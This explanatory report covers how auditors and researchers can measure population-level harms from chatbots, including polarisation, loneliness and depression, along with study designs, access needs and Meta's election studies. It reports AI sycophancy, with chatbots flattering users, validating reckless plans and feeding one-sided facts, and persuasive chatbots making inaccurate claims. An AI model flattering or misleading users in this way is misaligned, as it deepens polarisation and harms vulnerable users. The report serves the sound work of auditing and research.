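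Attitude extremity is how far a person's view on a policy is from neutral. On a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral, people at 20 and 80 both have an extremity of 30. A chatbot can change many people's minds without making them more extreme on average, so an auditor who measures only persuasion cannot tell whether the product is polarising its users. For example, if a chatbot persuades two people to view higher immigration more favourably, moving one from 40 to 50 and the other from 60 to 70, their average attitude shifts by 10 points but their average extremity is still 10.

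Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured extremity directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In three experiments, 3,285 people had brief conversations about political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Validation left people more extreme and more certain, and challenges had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but rated the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

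The researchers also tried to separate the effects of flattery and one-sided facts. One-sided facts made people's views more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If this is right, a company could remove all the compliments from its chatbot and still polarise people, because the chatbot would still give them only the facts that suit their views. The sycophancy tests described earlier would mostly miss this, since they measure approval of the user and not missing evidence. An auditor could test for it fairly easily by asking about gun control as a supporter and then as an opponent, and checking whether the chatbot mentions the same studies both times.

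These experiments used chatbots researchers had told to agree or disagree, so they show what strong sycophancy can do, not what a particular product does by default. The conversations were also too brief to show whether the effect lasts or builds up over months.

### Experiments on persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the AISI persuasion study mentioned earlier. In its three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to 19 models about 707 political issues. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message from the same model. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved attitudes by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, but about 30% of the checkable claims it produced were inaccurate. A month after ordinary conversations,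 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

On the same day, *Nature* published *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a related study in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Among about 2,300 Americans, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by around 10 points. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

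The effects are convincing because the samples are large and participants were randomly assigned. But the researchers told the chatbots to persuade, which a company wouldn't normally do, so the results are most useful for an audit of misuse, such as whether a campaign could use a product to canvass voters nonstop. Neither study shows that chatbots make people dislike their opponents.

### An experiment on hostility

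The best evidence that software design can change hostility comes from social media. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them down some users' feeds and up other users' feeds.

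People who saw fewer hostile posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in such feelings in the United States. Earlier experiments with Meta during the 2020 election changed people's feeds but had little effect on polarisation, perhaps because they didn't target hostile posts as precisely.

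Ten days is too short to show whether the effect would last, fade or grow. The method may matter more to auditors than the result, because it didn't require X's cooperation. Outsiders could try something similar on chatbots by paying people to install an extension that adds an instruction to their political questions, such as "include the best evidence on the other side".

Auditors would need a lot of volunteers. If people's ratings typically drift by about 15 points between two surveys for unrelated reasons, a trial would need almost 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect. Most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot, so the average effect might be far smaller than 2 points. A company could recruit enough people for an A/B test within a day, but it would have to add a thermometer question to its usual measures.

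### Chatbots that reduce conspiracy belief or hostility

Chatbots can also weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (*Science*, 2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered that evidence point by point, reduced their belief by about 20% on average. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact checker who reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims found one misleading and none false.

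Another study found that a chatbot's tone can affect polarisation. In two experiments by Hruschka and Appel, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, 1,035 US adults discussed strongly held views with a chatbot that disagreed with them. One version was blunt, another hedged and acknowledged the person's view, and a third also asked questions and paraphrased what the person had said. People who talked to the third version became less extreme on the issue and less hostile towards those who disagreed with them.

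The same technology can harden or soften people's views, depending on how the company sets it up. An auditor therefore needs a trial of the product itself, and can't fail it because sycophantic chatbots polarised people in an experiment, or pass it because a different chatbot talked people out of conspiracy theories. Everyday use may be closer to the experiment with sycophantic chatbots, since few people ask a chatbot to challenge them. But in a survey that Tech and Social Cohesion cites, 77% of participants wished AI offered more alternative views and corrections.

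### Tests of political even-handedness

Because trials are slow, companies mostly test whether their chatbots' answers look politically fair. In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from five political positions ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, such as stating a political opinion as its own, covering only one side or escalating the user's anger. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of bias.

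The denominator matters here too, because it includes answers about recipes, homework and computer code. If one answer in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of political answers. An auditor should ask for the percentage of political answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) uses 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Republican policy and one for an essay supporting the Democratic alternative. A Claude model checks whether the model being tested answers both requests equally willingly and equally well. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and above GPT-5, which scored 89%. All of these models are now old. Anthropic published the test even though its own model didn't come first, which counts in the test's favour.

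Independent researchers who asked the public got less flattering results. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked 10,007 Americans to judge pairs of answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions, and collected about 180,000 judgements. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant they saw.

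This doesn't necessarily contradict the companies' results, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides of an issue and still lean one way when asked plainly, "Should taxes go up?" The models also differed, since the survey came out some months before the companies' tests. The American left and right are a poor guide to neutrality in other countries. For the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics*, experts in 15 countries rated eight chatbots' answers for neutrality, accuracy, balance and tone.

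### Who decides what is true or neutral?

All these tests need someone to decide what a good answer is, and people disagree about who has the right to do so. In 2024, Brendan Carr, a Republican member of the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of helping to censor conservative views. People who share his opinion would put little trust in a certificate that relied only on NewsGuard's list of false claims, even if every claim on the list was indeed false.

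An auditor can limit tests to narrow factual claims. The Open Data Institute (ODI) built a benchmark from the British government's website, GOV.UK, using content on matters such as benefits, taxes and immigration. Few people would dispute what the official guidance requires, although the answer key needs updating whenever the rules change. An auditor can also avoid judging truth by checking whether a chatbot's sources support what it writes. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

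Narrow claims leave out a lot of what worries people. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimise conspiracy theories. A chatbot could list ten genuine voting errors from ten different elections, each of which would pass a narrow test, and leave a reader convinced that fraud is common.

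Panels of raters from different political parties could judge framing of this kind. If Democrats and Republicans both consider an answer unfair, their verdict is hard to dismiss as partisan. But Rathje and colleagues found that people see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased, so their ratings partly reflect whether they agree with the answer. Raters from both parties can also make the same mistake. It would make sense for the auditor to use panels to judge tone and balance, have specialists judge facts, and publish the specialists' reasons.

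Treating both sides equally can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose one user asks for an article arguing that a certified election was stolen, and another asks for one arguing that it was fair. A chatbot that writes only the second article would score worse on a test of mirrored requests, although it is right to treat the two differently. Such a test should therefore use questions of value, such as how high taxes ought to be, and exclude pairs in which one side depends on a false claim. Someone still has to decide which pairs to exclude, but this is a small decision that others can see.

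Publishing the test questions lets critics challenge those decisions. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers, so anyone who thinks an answer is slanted can point to the sentence. But companies can then fix their answers to the published questions without fixing anything else. After NPR shared the failed queries with Microsoft, those queries stopped producing AI summaries, and Google said it had updated some of its answers too. Those may be real improvements, but an auditor would no longer learn much about either product by repeating the same questions.

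Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, which is a sensible compromise. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.991, so there was little sign that companies had trained for the published ones. An auditor of news answers could do the same and replace the questions regularly. It could publish the private questions after retiring them, so that critics could check whether the test had been fair.

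## Why is harm to a population harder to measure than a bad answer?

An auditor can find a bad answer by reading a transcript. Harm to a population is an increase in how common or severe a bad outcome is across everyone affected, including people who never use the product. To measure it, researchers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the product. Nobody can observe the latter, so they need a comparison group, such as non-users or people who got a different version, and good comparison groups are scarce.

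### Why a benchmark score is not a harm rate

A chatbot that fails 5% of the cases in a benchmark on suicide risk could harm a few people or thousands. To estimate the number, an auditor would also need to know how many risky conversations it has, how often it fails in those, and how much a failure raises the chance that someone gets hurt. If it has a million risky conversations, fails in 0.5% of them, and one failure in a thousand leads to harm that would not have happened otherwise, it harms 5 people. If it instead fails in 5% of those conversations and one failure in ten leads to such harm, it harms 5,000.

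Harm can rise even when a product's score improves. If a new version fails half as often in risky conversations but has three times as many of them, total harm rises by half.

*Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests lack construct validity for harms that develop over repeated conversations. For example, an auditor can establish that a reply contains manipulative language without knowing whether it changed anyone's decision. Most tests also assume that all users are alike, but people differ and models adapt to them.

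Ibrahim and colleagues suggest first running experiments with people to find out which kinds of reply affect them, then using cheap tests to count those replies. The Stanford experiments are a start, since they linked validating replies to people's willingness to make up after a conflict. But Ibrahim and colleagues warn that controlled studies can miss wider effects, such as changes in institutions and social arrangements.

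Monitoring after release should fill some of these gaps, but it has limits too. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-4, lists limits collected from three workshops and 87 papers. Incident logs record individual cases, so they can miss harm that is spread over thousands of people and too slight to notice in any one of them. What gets logged also depends heavily on news coverage. One workshop participant expected pop-up surveys to get answers only from unhappy users.

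Rao and colleagues limit their report to monitoring AI systems themselves and leave out societal indicators, which would include national rates of loneliness. A company could therefore monitor its chatbot thoroughly and still not know whether the chatbot was making the public lonelier.

### Troubled users and missing non-users

People who are already struggling may be more likely to use chatbots, so in a simple comparison of users with non-users, problems that came first can look like harm from the chatbot. Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). People who felt less socially connected went on to use chatbots more for company, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes in how connected they felt. It did predict more loneliness on a single question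 about emotional isolation. Dunn thinks the influence may run both ways, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

Studies of AI use and depression can reach different results depending on their method. In January 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues published a survey that linked daily AI use with depressive symptoms, according to Harvard Kennedy School. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, May 2026) used repeated surveys to imitate a randomised trial of frequent AI use. The researchers found no link with later depressive symptoms, though they could not exclude harm to vulnerable people. This method can adjust only for differences that the surveys recorded. The last survey was in January 2025, before OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update.

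Non-users are also becoming rarer. JCOTS cites a survey in which 64% of US teenagers use chatbots. The remaining non-users differ from users in many other ways. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) reports that 73% of US adults without a high-school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree. Older and poorer people also use it less. A study that compares users with non-users is therefore partly comparing young graduates with older people who left school early. Researchers can compare heavy users with light ones instead, but then they have to explain why some people use chatbots so much.

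### Effects on people who do not use chatbots

Suppose a woman starts asking a chatbot for the recipes and advice she used to get from her sister. The sister has never used a chatbot, but she now gets fewer calls and becomes lonelier too. This spillover contaminates any comparison between the two sisters.

If chatbots made users lonelier by 0.10 points on some scale and non-users by 0.08, a comparison of the two groups would show a difference of only 0.02. If half the population used chatbots, the average rise across the population would be 0.09, more than four times as large. Such spillovers to non-users can also make a product look worse than it is, for instance if users pass on good medical advice to friends who don't use it.

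Parikh and colleagues compare this spillover to air pollution, which reaches people regardless of what they choose to do. Misinformation and polarisation probably spill over more than most harms. A fake news report hurts the people who read it, and a man who has come to despise half his town may be unpleasant to those people.

### Changing products and slow harm

The flattering GPT-4o update lasted only a few days, so a researcher who surveyed users every six months would have had almost no chance of isolating its effect. Products also adapt to each person, so even on a single day "the effect of ChatGPT" is an average over many different experiences.

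Researchers can at least record the product's version. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) linked each review of Character.AI's app to the version available when the user posted it, but did not follow individual users. A drop in ratings after an update could therefore be partly due to different people writing reviews.

Slow harm is even harder to measure, because a study has to run for longer while the product keeps changing. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. During the study, the company barred people under 18 from open-ended chats. Users who stayed heavily engaged tended to have lower well-being, which the researchers attribute mainly to spending less time with other people in person. But they measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up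 survey, so unhappiness may have led people to withdraw and chat more.

Only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey. A panel that kept losing people at that rate would have to start with nearly 20,000 to have 1,000 left after three years. Long waits for results are one reason Orben and Matias want to test safer designs before the evidence of harm is complete.

### Small shifts and damaged minorities

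Even a perfectly fair comparison may need a very large number of people. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Reliably detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,200 people per group, and halving the shift quadruples that number. A trial the size of the one by OpenAI and MIT, with 981 people split into two groups, could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.18 standard deviations or more, nine times as large.

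Researchers can reduce the sample size they need by measuring everyone before the trial as well as after. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves the sample, to about 20,000 per group. That is still far more than most academic teams could recruit.

A shift of 0.02 standard deviations would be imperceptible to most people, but it could matter a great deal across a country. Suppose symptom scores follow a normal distribution and people need treatment if they score more than two standard deviations above the mean. In a population of 100 million, about 2,275,000 people are over that threshold. If everyone's score rises by 0.02 standard deviations, about 2,385,000 are over it, so 110,000 more people need treatment. Real symptom scores usually don't fit a normal distribution this neatly, so the figure is only a rough guide.

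The same change in the average could also come from a small group getting much worse. If 1% of people worsened by two standard deviations and nobody else changed, the average would again move by 0.02 standard deviations, but about 477,000 more people would cross the threshold. If the other 99% each improved by about 0.02 standard deviations, the average would not move, and a certifier who relied on it would pass a product that had badly hurt a million people.

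Studies of chatbots show that averages can hide differences between users. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults who used a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, a large improvement, yet the researchers classed 57.2% of participants as non-responding. The study had no comparison group, so some of the average improvement might have occurred without the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions.

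An auditor should name the groups most at risk before a trial begins and recruit extra people from them. If researchers look for a harmed group only afterwards, they will probably find one that appears harmed by chance. Extra recruitment helps because a group that makes up 1% of users would contribute only about 390 people to a sample of 39,200, enough to detect a shift of about 0.2 within the group but not a much smaller one.

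### Study designs that could help

No single design deals with all of these obstacles. The table shows which ones each design mostly removes and which it leaves.

| Design | What it mostly removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised withdrawal | Selection; the lack of non-users | Spillover; slow harm; distress caused by the withdrawal |
| Staggered release in random order | Selection; the lack of non-users; confusion with other product changes | Spillover; harm that appears after everyone has the feature |
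| Randomising by school or region | Selection; spillover within each group | Spillover between groups; slow harm; the need for many groups |
| Pooled company A/B tests | Selection; small samples | Spillover; slow harm; outcomes that companies don't record |
| Donated chat logs | Doubt about what the product wrote, and when | Selection of donors; effects outside the chat |
| Panels | Some doubt about which came first, and some slow harm | Unrecorded differences between people; dropout; product changes |
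| Harm registries | The risk that an average hides severe cases | Selection; no count of unharmed users |

### Taking chatbots away

When non-users are scarce, researchers can ask users to stop. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services.

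Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, who also saw more people in person. Some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI. The trial found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. Two weeks after it ended, the two-week group was still less lonely.

This is some of the best evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use affects people's social lives, since most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks. But the effect is uncertain, because the trial was designed to detect shifts of at least 0.3 and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants also knew which group they were in, which may have affected how lonely they said they were.

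Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most attached to it. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, who could earn a much larger bonus. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they tried to correct for the dropouts, but no correction can fully make up for missing answers.

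Withdrawal can also hurt people. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 events in which companies shut down or changed AI companions, and analysed Reddit posts around 19 of them. After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%, although the second estimate is also consistent with no change. Apart from shutdowns and loss of access, the study included only changes that had drawn documented complaints, so the typical product change is probably less upsetting than these.

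In a trial that takes a companion chatbot away from people who already use it, their grief at losing it would make the chatbot look beneficial, even if they would have been better off never starting. Researchers could reduce this problem by following people beyond the first few weeks or by lowering use gradually.

Research on social media suggests how large such trials might need to be. PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025) reports that leaving Facebook improved a measure of emotional well-being by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041. Even that trial would have been too small to reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. For the Instagram part, researchers sent 2.6 million invitations and included 15,585 people in the main analysis, or 0.6%. Few outside teams could send so many invitations, and the people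 who accept may differ from other users.

Researchers can also encourage a randomly chosen group of people to use chatbots more. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, registered a trial in which one group has daily personal conversations with an AI for 28 days and the other carries on as usual. They plan to measure real-life interactions as well as how lonely people feel. Such a trial can separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from the reasons people normally seek one out, but four weeks is again too short to detect harm that develops slowly.

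### Releasing features in stages

Companies rarely need to give every user a new feature on the same day. The maker of the café chatbot could give its memory feature to a random third of users in January, another third in April and the rest in July. Until July, the users still waiting would be a fair comparison group. Other updates would reach all three groups at once, so they would be much less likely to distort the result. Every user would still get the feature by the end of July.

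Without random timing, the comparison is much weaker. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users, before and after they took up an AI companion, with people who had not taken one up. The groups had shown similar trends beforehand, which makes the comparison more credible. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that posts by users of Replika, a companion app, came to show more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

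But in interviews for the same project, users often said they had turned to AI companions during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A man whose wife leaves him in March and who downloads Replika in April may have looked much like everyone else until February. Similar trends before the download therefore can't rule out the possibility that an event such as the separation caused both the distress and the download. Choosing the release date at random can rule this out, because the date is then unrelated to events in users' lives.

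A staggered release allows a comparison only until the last group gets the feature. If memory does most of its damage after a year, a six-month release would miss it. A regulator could ask the company to keep a small random group without the feature for longer, unless the feature is an important safeguard.

### Randomising schools or regions

Researchers can measure spillover by assigning whole groups to each arm of a trial, so that most of a person's friends are in the same arm. For example, pupils at some schools might get a chatbot that encourages them to ask a classmate before it answers, while pupils at other schools keep the ordinary version.

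This greatly reduces statistical precision, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. The necessary sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.98. Detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations then takes about 77,700 people, or more than 1,550 groups, in each arm.

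Larger groups don't solve the problem. If the correlation stayed at 0.02, a trial would need at least 785 groups per arm, even if each group contained a million people. The correlation is often lower in large groups, but a trial that randomised the 50 US states would still have little chance of detecting such a small effect. Randomising schools or small towns is more realistic, although pupils also have friends elsewhere and talk to strangers online.

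Researchers can learn more about spillover by varying the share of people treated. If a quarter of pupils at some schools and three-quarters at others got the new version, researchers could compare the pupils who didn't get it in the two groups of schools. Any difference would come from their classmates' use.

The trials by Fang and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues both randomised individuals, so neither could measure spillover. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a randomised trial of the app Flourish at several institutions. It shows that researchers can run a multi-site trial of an AI product, but Flourish is meant to improve well-being, so the trial is a poor guide to harm from general-purpose chatbots.

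### Pooling companies' A/B tests

A large company could find 39,200 people per group within minutes, but it would have to survey them to learn how they are. If only 2% answered, it would have to invite almost 2 million people per group. It would also need to check that the two versions had similar response rates, since a version that drove unhappy people away could otherwise look harmless.

Smaller companies could combine their results. Four companies, each with 10,000 survey responses per group, could together detect a shift of 0.02, which none of them could detect reliably alone. They would have to agree on the questions in advance and submit every test, including any that went badly. An auditor should also publish each company's result separately, with its margin of error, because the average could look harmless even if one product was harmful.

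Experiments inside companies have already produced evidence about AI's effects on work. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Cui and colleagues that draws on three field experiments with software developers. To study the harms covered here, companies would have to measure well-being and attitudes with the same care.

### Logs, panels and registries

Donated chat logs record what a product wrote and when, which people often remember badly. In the withdrawal trial, participants who had given up AI for two weeks later reported much lower use than the other group. Among the 326 people who shared their usage data, the difference in recorded use between the groups was not significant. The sample was small, but this mismatch is a good reason not to rely on self-reports alone.

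Donors are unlikely to be typical, however. The most suspicious users may refuse, and people who had a bad experience may be especially keen to take part. Companies' logs avoid much of this problem and are far larger. OpenAI's study of emotional use covered nearly 40 million interactions, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*.

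Panel surveys follow the same people for years, so they can show whether distress or heavy AI use came first. Health researchers already run large ones, and adding questions about AI would be fairly cheap. Parikh and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no nationally representative survey yet linked AI use to health outcomes. They suggest following adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression, recording their chatbot use for a year through surveys and app logs, and checking who becomes depressed. The results would still depend on how well researchers measured the other factors that lead to both depression and chatbot use.

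Registries are better at finding severe cases that an average would hide. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, of which 102 involved delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. People who reported their own experiences gave very different accounts from those who reported someone else's. The share who mentioned isolation, for example, differed by 54 percentage points. The harms a registry records will therefore depend on whether users or their relatives fill in the form.

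Researchers can also look for harms that people describe online but don't formally report. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts, and it flagged 575,000 as being about harm from AI. The results showed new concerns growing, such as grief over discontinued AI companions. In a manual check, about 30% of the flagged posts were not about AI harm. Rowe and colleagues also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, so the search is useful as an early warning but not as an estimate of how common any harm is.

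A registry could do more if it ran alongside a staggered release. Suppose the café chatbot's maker gives its memory feature to a random 10 million users and makes another 10 million wait a year. If two in every ten thousand people normally have a first psychotic episode each year, the group without memory will have about 2,000 cases. If memory raises the risk by 10%, the group with it will have about 2,200, a difference too large to attribute to chance. But if families report only one case in ten, the registry will receive about 200 reports from one group and 220 from the other, a difference that could easily occur by chance. For rare harms, getting a larger share of cases reported may therefore matter as much as enrolling more users.

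## What access do auditors and scientists need?

The access an auditor needs depends on the question. Anyone with an account can check whether a chatbot flatters a new user, but nobody outside the company can see how many real users it flatters, or what happened when the company tried a less flattering version. The table uses the café chatbot to compare six levels of access.

| Access | What an auditor could learn | What would stay hidden |
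|---|---|---|
| Public account | Whether the chatbot flatters a new user who describes his plan | How often it does so over thousands of conversations |
| Programming interface (API) | How often the model flatters simulated users | Effects of memory, notifications and the product's own instructions and safeguards |
| Full product, with control of memory and age settings | Whether memory or a teenager's account changes the replies | What real users write, and how they fare |
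| Usage logs | How real conversations develop over months, and how many go wrong | What happens to users after they close the app |
| Internal A/B tests | Whether the memory feature changed what users did | Outcomes the company didn't record |
| Design documents and staff interviews | Why the company added memory, and which risks it knew about | Whether the documents and the staff's accounts are complete |

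No level of access replaces the others. Staff interviews might reveal that a manager worried about the memory feature, but a test account is a better way to find out what the chatbot tells a 14-year-old. The company also can't prepare ordinary accounts for the auditor, so an auditor with special access should repeat some tests on accounts opened without the company's knowledge, to check that the public gets the same product.

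### What an API leaves out

Many outside tests, including the one with 30 simulated patients, use only an API. But OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o's flattery was a change to ChatGPT's hidden instructions. A tester using the API, without those instructions, would have seen no improvement. An API test would also miss the harm if a company started sending lonely users a message every evening.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six AI developers and found that researchers often had no access to filters and content moderation systems. Most developers also did not say clearly when they changed a model or the components around it, which made results hard to reproduce. An API test can therefore make a product look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

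Features can also interact. Suppose an auditor runs the same 100 conversations on adult and teenage accounts, with memory off and with memory on. On adult accounts, the chatbot approves of reckless plans in 10% of conversations with memory off and 14% with memory on. On teenage accounts, the rate is 10% with memory off and 30% with memory on. An auditor who tested memory only on adult accounts would miss the 30% rate.

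Such tests are slow because a chatbot's memory of a user builds up over weeks. The company could help by letting auditors load a prepared memory into test accounts and by keeping the product's version fixed until they finish.

### The safe-harbour proposal

An outside researcher who gives a false age or tries to provoke a dangerous reply may be breaking the company's terms. A ban can disrupt the researcher's other work, which may depend on the same account. A 2024 open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, called for a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or ban good-faith researchers who follow the usual rules for reporting flaws. The Knight First Amendment Institute published a summary of the proposal by researchers from MIT, Princeton, Stanford and elsewhere.

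The legal worry has some basis. OpenAI tried to get The New York Times's lawsuit against it dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

Companies already had similar protections for people looking for security faults, such as ways to break into an account, but these usually didn't cover research into harmful replies. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, allowed deliberate stress testing but made no explicit legal promise. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection.

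It is hard to tell researchers from people with bad intentions. Under the proposal, this would mostly be decided afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the reporting rules would lose protection, and independent third parties could help review disputed cases.

The reporting rules come from computer security, where researchers tell a company about a flaw and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. These rules suit a trick that defeats a safeguard, but they suit sycophancy less well because it is a matter of degree and the company may not accept that it is a flaw. A safe harbour should probably name the harms covered here and allow only a fixed delay before publication.

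A safe harbour also gives researchers no new data, and most depend on company programmes to get it. Harrington and Vermeulen found that some developers offered cheaper API access or invited outsiders to test models before release, but the developers chose the researchers and could favour work that suited their own priorities. A few academics get real usage data through partnerships, as MIT did with OpenAI. The Center for Humane Technology describes these arrangements as one-off and time-limited, and says researchers need contacts inside the company even to ask for access. It also warns that researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

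### Meta's 2020 election studies

Social media provides the best-documented test of such a partnership. Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of outside academics ran experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. They showed some users posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm, and removed reshared posts from other users' feeds. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, a later paper from the partnership, reports the effects of removing political adverts from some users' feeds for six weeks.

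The academics had protections that researchers who work with AI companies might want to copy. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the company did not pay them and that they had full intellectual independence. They also had the final say over the papers' conclusions, according to University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Facebook’s Algorithm Is ‘Influential’ but Doesn’t Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. But Meta held all the data and shared only certain kinds with them.

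The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports their main result, that the algorithms strongly influenced what people saw but changing them did not sway participants' political attitudes. The later study of adverts found no detectable effect on polarisation, political knowledge or turnout.

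Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the Meta 2020 US election research partnership throughout. He concluded that its studies were rigorous, ethical and trustworthy, but that the partnership should not be a model for future collaborations because the academics had "independence by permission" from Meta (Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*).

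He objected largely to who set the agenda. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* reports that Meta's researchers expected the experiments on users' feeds to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The order of publication affects what the public hears first, though it doesn't make any single paper wrong. When the papers came out, Meta executive Nick Clegg wrote that they added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone do little to cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reports that some of the academics disagreed with the company's interpretation.

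For a chatbot, an outside body could choose which experiments to run and publish the results together. The company would still have to run the experiments, but it could not publish the most reassuring results first.

### The emergency changes

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported that people with a chronological feed saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people with Facebook's usual algorithm. Some readers took this as evidence that the algorithm protects people from misinformation.

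In a letter to *Science*, other researchers objected that the algorithm had not been in its usual state. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the news feed in 2020, which it called "break glass" measures, some of them to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The researchers wrote that the public does not know the exact timing and effects of most of these changes, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures*.

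Suppose, for example, that untrustworthy sources normally make up 4% of what the algorithm shows, that emergency measures cut this to 2%, and that a chronological feed would show 3% throughout. An experiment during the emergency would find that the algorithm reduces exposure to these sources, even though the algorithm normally increases it.

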